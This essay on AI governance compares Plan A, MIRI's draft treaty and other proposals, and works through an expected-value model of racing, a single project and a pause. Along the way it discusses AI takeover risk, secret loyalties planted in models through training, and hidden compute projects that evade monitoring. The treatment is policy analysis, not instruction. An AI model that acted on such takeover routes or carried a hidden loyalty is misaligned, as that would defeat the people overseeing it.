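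Under Plan A, governments give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned. Human leaders still make everyday policy, but if a president attempted a coup and ordered a launch, the AI would refuse. Nobody can override this veto, which is part of how the plan prevents a human monopoly of force. The veto is safe only if the alignment work has succeeded.

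### How openness could spread power

Under a proposal called total research transparency, AI companies would have to publish almost everything about how they train their models, except the weights and their customers' conversations. Competitors could copy the leader's methods and catch up while the ceiling held the leader back. Several companies in several countries would then sell roughly equal models, and a government that distrusted one supplier could turn to another.

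Publication would also help outsiders find a model's secret loyalties by letting them read its training code. In a discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, one reader would rather have the weights, since researchers have more tools for examining them. An author concedes that most of the training data would sit in a closed database that only AIs could fully audit. Publishing the code would therefore make a secret loyalty harder to plant, but not impossible.

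Openness also solves a problem Carlsmith identified. Rival states would not trust a joint regulator with their AI secrets, but under Plan A there would be few secrets to leak. However, the United States would give up its lead in methods, and its companies would lose much of their profit.

The plan spreads power among companies more than among states. The United States and China would control the ceiling, and most other countries would join as observers without a real vote. In return they would get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Even the balance between the two leaders would need constant attention. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold within ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

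If the agreement collapsed, the world would have far more chips than when the agreement began, and a new race could be even faster. The proposed answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each side could easily seize the other's. If the agreement then collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than lose them, and a new race would start with roughly the computing power of the old one. One critic has pointed out that it is hard to imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this.

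### What the untraced chips imply

The authors assume that China hides the missing 1.5 per cent of chips and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

A rough calculation suggests that the decade depends heavily on slowing algorithmic progress. Suppose that all the world's chips at the start of the agreement were just enough for an intelligence explosion. A project with 1.5 per cent of them would need methods 67 times as efficient. Reaching that would take 3.8 years if efficiency tripled every year, or 2.3 years if it rose sixfold every year. It would take ten years only if efficiency grew by no more than about 52 per cent a year.

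A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than half. The reader imagines an Indian company that improves its model and publishes only a vague account of how. An American agency with 200 staff, 50 of whom mainly care about a data centre that is harming fish, takes months to respond, and by then other companies have copied the method. If regulators only halved the speed of progress, the hidden project would need 7.6 years if efficiency had been tripling and 4.7 years if it had been rising sixfold.

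This calculation leaves out some of the project's difficulties. Its chips would wear out, perhaps after five years, and it would have to hide its staff from foreign spies. But its staff could read everything the legal projects published, so the openness that guards against secret loyalties would also help cheaters.

The best protection is that the legal projects keep advancing. A hidden AI as good as a human expert gives China little advantage if everyone can already buy an equally good one. Legal projects would also keep getting new chips, and if their supply doubled every year, the hidden share would fall from 1.5 to about 0.05 per cent in five years. The danger is greatest during the pause, when only the hidden project keeps advancing. This is one reason the plan is to reach a high level of capability before pausing, and to finish within a decade or two.

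The reader who imagined the Indian company would rather destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, because governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas and rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years. The authors' side replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then matter far more, because nobody else would have advanced AI.

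### Who could abuse Plan A

Critics point out that the plan describes in detail how to destroy computers but hardly explains how governments would settle a dispute before doing so. In the scenario, governments ban a training method when a majority, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, but no similar instrument could detect that an AI project had become dangerous, so leaders would have to rely on experts who often disagree. One country might also threaten another's data centres over something unrelated to AI.

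The authors reply that they left the structure loose on purpose and would welcome a better one, and that arguing over evidence everyone can see would still be an improvement. That is fair if the alternative is an open race. But governments have to sign the agreement first, and they are unlikely to expose their economies to a rival without knowing the rules.

China might not want the agreement. It leads the United States in robots, batteries and electricity, and may not believe that being some months behind in AI will ruin it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of the debate, includes the argument that China would accept equality in AI but never a deal that made American superiority permanent. The paper accepts that its case would be weaker if China caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

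Another common complaint is about surveillance. The economy would depend on AI for almost everything, and nearly all AI would run in data centres that governments could monitor. The plan bans new open-weight models at the frontier, so people could not avoid monitoring by running such a model themselves. Some customers would get a guarantee that nobody stored their conversations. But at the plan's upper limits, the full guarantee would cover the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while 100 billion, a million times as many, would run without any guarantee.

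*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to people who called the chip controls a "global panopticon". It describes a Washington insider who would propose rules that seemed obvious, and technologists who would respond that enforcing them would take a world dictatorship. This is a good answer to people who object to counting chips, but a weaker one to the worry about privacy, because knowing where a chip is reveals much less than reading what people ask the AI running on it.

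Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects that the plan's checks would catch a country that broke the agreement but not a government that abused it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the American government can already look inside data centres, take over a company's production or block its exports, and that network monitors would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see now. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June supports this reply, since it showed how much power the government already had. But using that power is difficult, and a company can challenge it in court. Monitors in every data centre would make access easy and routine.

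Plan A would ban open weights on the grounds that removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less computing power than training a new model from published code. One of its authors has since conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use, although terrorists would probably use open models to engineer pandemics eventually. The ban therefore seems to be the easiest part for negotiators to soften.

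Under Plan A, between two and five parties could shut down advanced computing for everyone, themselves included. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers this much better than a pause button that lets its owners cut off people they dislike and carry on themselves. A government would rarely want to press a button that also ruined its own economy, though a government that depended less on AI might be more willing.

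Governments could also agree to Plan A and then carry out a harsher version. The threat of mutual destruction deters them from leaving the agreement, but not from dropping the privacy rules together. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects that a government convinced of the danger would just take over the AI companies. The project replies that several governments sharing control would be less dangerous than one dictator, and that openness would make it harder for officials to bully companies, because the public could check their reasons. Openness might restrain an American president, but it would do little in China, where the public can't remove its leaders.

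### A treaty that stops development

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future so far, but doubts it would work. Soares expects people working with AIs on alignment would reach wrong answers and continue anyway. In 2025 a team at MIRI published a stricter alternative, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

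The draft treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading open models of 2025 needed, and would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

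The treaty also bans research on better training methods, because such methods would weaken these limits. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. People who reported violations could get asylum abroad.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty and act only by consensus. A separate technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits, and each council member could veto its decisions. Any approved training run would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Other countries could make recommendations but would have no vote.

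The two governments alone could grant permission, but they would not have a monopoly on the technology, since neither could build a stronger model than the other. They would still have some dangerous privileges. The council must consent to any inspection of a suspicious site, so either government could block one on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies. The treaty also lets members sabotage or bomb a project that is trying to build superintelligence. The council would review the attack afterwards, but if it acts only by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

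MIRI's team accepts that governments could misuse parts of the treaty, but argues that without the treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This is a serious argument if superintelligence is near. It is weaker if the halt lasts several decades, which the team thinks may be necessary, because governments would have the powers the treaty gives them for that whole time.

| Question | Plan A | MIRI's treaty |
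|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is allowed? | National regulators, while the United States and China agree on the ceiling | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Who inspects? | Auditors from each side, and anyone who reads the published research | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and spies |
| Who may resume? | Companies in licensed data centres, as the ceiling rises | Nobody until the council agrees |
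| Who can leave? | Either side, but both would lose their new data centres | Any country, after 12 months' notice and giving up its large chip clusters |

A small country that left MIRI's treaty would have to surrender its chips and could face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Nobody could easily impose the same terms on the United States or China, whose departure would do the most damage, so in practice the right to leave would be worth most to them.

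The plan for resuming AI development is the least detailed part of the draft. It suggests several possible conditions, including a long record of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, and a "globally-monitored AI development project". If that meant one project, the halt could end in the kind of monopoly it had been preventing. Plan A is much clearer on this point, because many companies would already be at the ceiling when governments raised it.

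### Which safeguards would help

Neither plan has a fixed end date. MIRI's treaty has unlimited duration, with a review every three years. Suppose that at each review both governments have an independent 90 per cent chance of wanting to continue. If the agreement lapses unless both renew it, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving five reviews. If it continues unless both want to end it, and neither withdraws, the chance is 95 per cent. The first rule could restart the race by accident, while the second would let one government prolong the delay for reasons unrelated to safety. A better arrangement might keep the limit on training in force by default but make the most intrusive powers, such as tracking researchers' jobs, expire unless legislatures renewed them.

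**Separate inspectors.** The technical body in MIRI's proposal can't permanently change the rules on its own. Its director can make urgent changes, but they lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. This limits the inspectors' power over governments but does less to protect the public from those governments, because the council appoints the director and can dismiss the director at any time. Giving the director a fixed term without dismissal would help. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a neutral data centre that both sides would verify and use for checks that keep the underlying data private. This would also help, because inspectors would have fewer secrets to misuse. Publication, as in Plan A, gives outsiders evidence against a biased regulator, but someone still has to act on that evidence.

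**A smaller gap between internal and public models.** The AI Futures Project also wants governments to limit how much more capable developers' internal models can be than the ones they sell. A developer could comply by releasing a new model or by waiting to build it. The limit should be on the difference in capability rather than a number of months, because if AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month gap would equal 30 months of progress at the old speed. It would also need an exception for defenders, because a strict rule would have denied them early access to Mythos Preview. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo suggests a related measure that would make companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research.

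**Access to existing AI.** Both plans let people keep using the AI they already have. This reduces what people give up during a delay, gives countries a reason to stay in the agreement, and prevents officials from keeping useful systems for themselves. Continued access is safe only if existing models can't help much in building dangerous ones. According to Amodei's account in September, that may no longer be true.

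### Proposals now before governments

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. China's progress relies heavily on copying American work, so an American slowdown would slow China too.

The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Much of the power would presumably go to that department, and therefore to a president who could dismiss its head. Congress and the courts could restrain both, but the law would not bind China. Casar has since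 made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

Britain wants to start with international principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unless negotiators add an enforcer, power would stay with each national government. That makes the Compact much less likely than either plan to create a monopoly, but a government that wanted to race could sign it and still do so.

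## A worked comparison of racing, a single project and a pause

A legislator voting on a bill like Sanders's has to weigh the risk of catastrophe, the danger of small-group control and the cost of waiting all at once. A single formula can combine them. Give a good future a value of 1, an AI catastrophe a value of 0 and small-group control a value of v. The expected value of an option is then

(1 − b)^T × (1 − r) × (1 − c(1 − v))

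The first factor is the chance that civilisation gets through T years of delay without some other disaster, where b is the yearly background risk. The second is the chance that AI then causes no catastrophe, where r is the risk that it does. The third is the average value of the future if neither happens. The future is worth v if a small group takes control, which has probability c, and 1 otherwise. A result of 0.6 is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a good future and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

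The inputs below are illustrations, except that b is Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 per cent a year.

| Option | Risk of catastrophe (r) | Chance of small-group control (c) | Years of delay (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Single project | 20% | 40% | 1 |
| Pause that holds | 10% | 25% | 5 |
| Pause that collapses at once | 35% | 30% | 0 |

The single project can use its lead to work on safety, but it has no domestic rivals to restrain its leaders. The pause gives researchers five years, though the people who enforce it gain some power. If the pause collapses, the result is worse than an ordinary race, because whoever kept the agreement will be behind and in a hurry, and the enforcers may keep their powers.

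If v is 0.3, the race is worth 0.7 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.602. A pause is worth H if it holds and F if it fails, so it is better than an alternative worth A if its chance of holding is more than (A − F) / (H − F). Here H is 0.739 and F is 0.514, so a pause is better than the race if its chance of holding is more than (0.602 − 0.514) / (0.739 − 0.514), or about 39 per cent.

| Value of small-group control (v) | Race | Single project | Pause that holds | Pause that collapses | Chance of holding at which the pause beats both alternatives |
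|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 39% |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 56% |

The race and the project are equally good when v is about 0.45. The best alternative to the pause is the race when v is lower and the project when v is higher. Somebody who thinks small-group control would be nearly as good as shared power should therefore demand a more reliable pause than somebody who sets v at 0.3, because they value the project much more.

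### Changing one input at a time

The next table keeps v at 0.3 and changes one input at a time until two options swap places.

| Input | Starting value | Where the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Race, risk of catastrophe | 30% | Above 33%, the project beats the race |
| Race, small-group control | 20% | Above 25%, the project beats the race |
| Project, risk of catastrophe | 20% | Below 16%, the project beats the race |
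| Project, small-group control | 40% | Below 35%, the project beats the race |
| Pause that holds, risk of catastrophe | 10% | Above 27%, the race beats the pause |
| Pause that holds, small-group control | 25% | Above 47%, the race beats the pause |
| Background risk | 0.1% a year | Above 4.1% a year, the race beats the pause |
| Length of the pause | 5 years | Above about 210 years, the race beats the pause |

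A change of five points or less in any of four inputs reverses the order of the race and the project. A pause that holds still ranks first after much larger changes. The harm from waiting hardly affects the result at this level of background risk. Even if b is set to 0.75 per cent, the share of people who die each year, a pause would need only a 44 per cent chance of holding to be worth choosing, up from 39 per cent.

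The result depends more on how badly a failed pause ends. If the risk of catastrophe after a collapse were 50 per cent instead of 35, the pause would need a 60 per cent chance of holding to beat the race. If a collapse only returned the world to the original race, any chance of holding would be enough.

### Evidence for the inputs

The published estimates of r are guesses, and they differ widely. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent if international cooperation buys ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent if almost nobody makes an effort. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has compared several strategies, assuming that governments or companies attempt each from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that a verified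 slowdown is substantially better than sabotage, burning a lead or racing.

Lifland also estimates the chance of a "great future". In the last two columns below, a great future has a value of 1, takeover 0, and everything in between either 0.3 or 0.9.

| Strategy | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Value if the rest is worth 0.3 | Value if the rest is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
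| Verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Leading company spends its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Race | 25% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.24 |

In the scenario, the sabotage strategy merges the main American developers into one project under the President, so it is the closest of the four to a single project. On Lifland's numbers it beats the race whatever value one gives to small-group control, so the ranking no longer reverses near 0.45. Because the factors multiply, the ranking depends on the ratio of the options' chances of avoiding catastrophe. Lifland estimates that a slowdown is 2.9 times as likely as a race to avoid takeover, whereas in the illustrative inputs a pause that holds is only 1.3 times as likely as a race to avoid catastrophe. The case for a slowdown is therefore much stronger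 for anyone who accepts Lifland's ratios.

Lifland's colleagues don't all accept these figures. Hamamoto reports that Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at roughly 70 per cent under the strategy in which the leading company spends its lead, while Lifland and Romeo Dean put it at about half and Greenblatt at about 20 per cent, though all five helped to write the same scenario. If v is 0.3, raising the single project's risk from 20 to 70 per cent cuts its value from 0.58 to 0.22. The AI Futures Project also expects the winner of a race to have little lead and not to slow down alone, which makes 20 per cent look optimistic for any project that has to race for its position.

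Readers who use other people's estimates should first check what each one measures. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a collection of expert figures, warns that the experts are answering at least four different questions. Some give the chance that AI kills everyone, and others the chance that it permanently subjugates people, that people lose control of it, or that things go very badly. A figure for things going very badly may already include dictatorship, so using it as r and then adding c could count that danger twice.

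The race's c of 20 per cent is close to Torges's estimate of 23 per cent for small-group control if developers solve alignment. But Torges's estimate is an average over many possible arrangements, and the AI Futures Project thinks a race would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree even if the AI were aligned, with a tiny group or one person controlling the only army of superintelligences for some months. Torges's figures imply a risk of about 32 per cent in a world where one country is already dominant. With a c of 32 per cent, the single project would narrowly beat the race, by 0.62 to 0.60.

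Evidence about v is weaker still. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that today's AI systems live up to human moral standards better than people do, though training might yet reward selfish behaviour in more capable ones. It also warns against judging a takeover by the average person, since the people who would seize power are unusual. The same is true of the AI systems that would do so. If those systems would still create something of value, the 0 assigned to an AI catastrophe is too low in that case, and v might even be negative by comparison.

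A government can look at earlier agreements to judge whether a pause would hold. Scott Alexander's examples, as Hamamoto summarises them, are the START and New START nuclear arms treaties, which lasted for decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted little more than two years. A five-year pause would need to last longer than the Iran deal but not nearly as long as the arms treaties. None of these agreements restricted anything as profitable as AI, and Gan's model suggests that an AI pause could become unstable within two years.

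### What the formula leaves out

**Correlated risks.** The calculation treats the danger of AI and the chance of a pause holding as unrelated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. In the dangerous world, the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent in a race, 18 per cent after a pause that holds and 55 per cent after one that collapses. In the safer world, these risks are 10, 2 and 15 per cent. The average risks and the other inputs are the same as before. If the pause has an even chance of holding in both worlds, it is worth 0.63. Its value rises to 0.67 if it holds only in the dangerous world and falls to 0.58, less than the value of the race, if it holds only in the safer one.

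Theory does not settle which is more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that states are more willing to pause when the potential catastrophe is worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a worse catastrophe deters nobody, because the risk appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy. In the first model, a state can avoid adding to the danger by pausing, which seems more realistic for two governments that can check on each other. But if the danger comes from very fast progress, that speed would also make cheating more tempting.

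A single r also combines several different dangers. Solving alignment would not stop people from misusing AI or, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, from handing over so much to it that human feedback no longer steers society. Suppose the race's 30 per cent risk combines a 20 per cent risk from misalignment with an independent 12.5 per cent risk from everything else. Perfect alignment would still leave a 12.5 per cent risk, so the pause could reach its 10 per cent only if governments also used the time to reduce the other dangers.

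**Partial outcomes.** The formula's three outcomes don't cover a war that killed a tenth of humanity, or a future in which power was widely shared but people governed badly. Lifland gives partial outcomes like these, between takeover and a great future, a 30 per cent chance under a verified slowdown.

A pause can also partly succeed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says the writer Raymond Arnold asked how long a deal would hold. The answer matters a great deal when choosing between a controlled slowdown and a shutdown. With v at 0.3, a pause that collapsed after two years and left a 30 per cent chance of small-group control would still do as well as the race if the work done in those years had cut the risk of catastrophe to about 24 per cent.

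**Negative v.** The formula still works if small-group control is worse than extinction, but the results change sharply. At v = −1, the race is worth 0.42, the project 0.16 and the pause that holds 0.45, and the pause needs an 85 per cent chance of holding to beat the race. Below about −1.3, the race beats even a pause that is certain to hold, because the pause carries a slightly higher risk of small-group control. Below about −1.5, the project is worse than certain extinction. For people who fear cruel rulers above all, the five-point difference in c between the race and the pause therefore matters most. If good safeguards brought the pause's c down to the race's 20 per cent, a pause that holds would again beat the race.

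**Choices revised midway.** Governments can learn during a pause and change their plans. Nate Soares thinks that trying Plan A could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down instead, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Suppose that after five years there is a three-quarters chance that the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent and a one-quarter chance that it is 34 per cent, so the average is still 10 per cent. If leaders could tell which it was, and in the bad case waited ten more years to bring the risk down to 14 per cent, the pause would be worth 0.78 instead of 0.74 (with v at 0.3). It would then need only a 33 per cent chance of holding to beat the race. In a race, governments cannot change course this way once someone has launched a superintelligence that people cannot shut down.

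**Actors who expect to be the holder.** The calculation gives small-group control the same value for everybody, but the people who choose between these options may expect to be in the small group. Suppose a citizen and the president who would run the single project agree about every risk. The president values control by the project's leaders at 1 and control by anyone else at 0.3, so the project is worth 0.80 to the president, more than the 0.74 from a pause that is certain to hold. The citizen values every kind of small-group control at 0.3, so the project is worth 0.58 to the citizen, less than the race.

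The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading AI companies reason similarly, and carry on because each considers himself "the lesser evil" compared with a rival or with Xi Jinping. Better estimates of r would not change such a leader's mind. In the example, the president would have to value the project's control below about 0.81, or doubt that the project would stay in the president's hands, before preferring a pause that was certain to hold.
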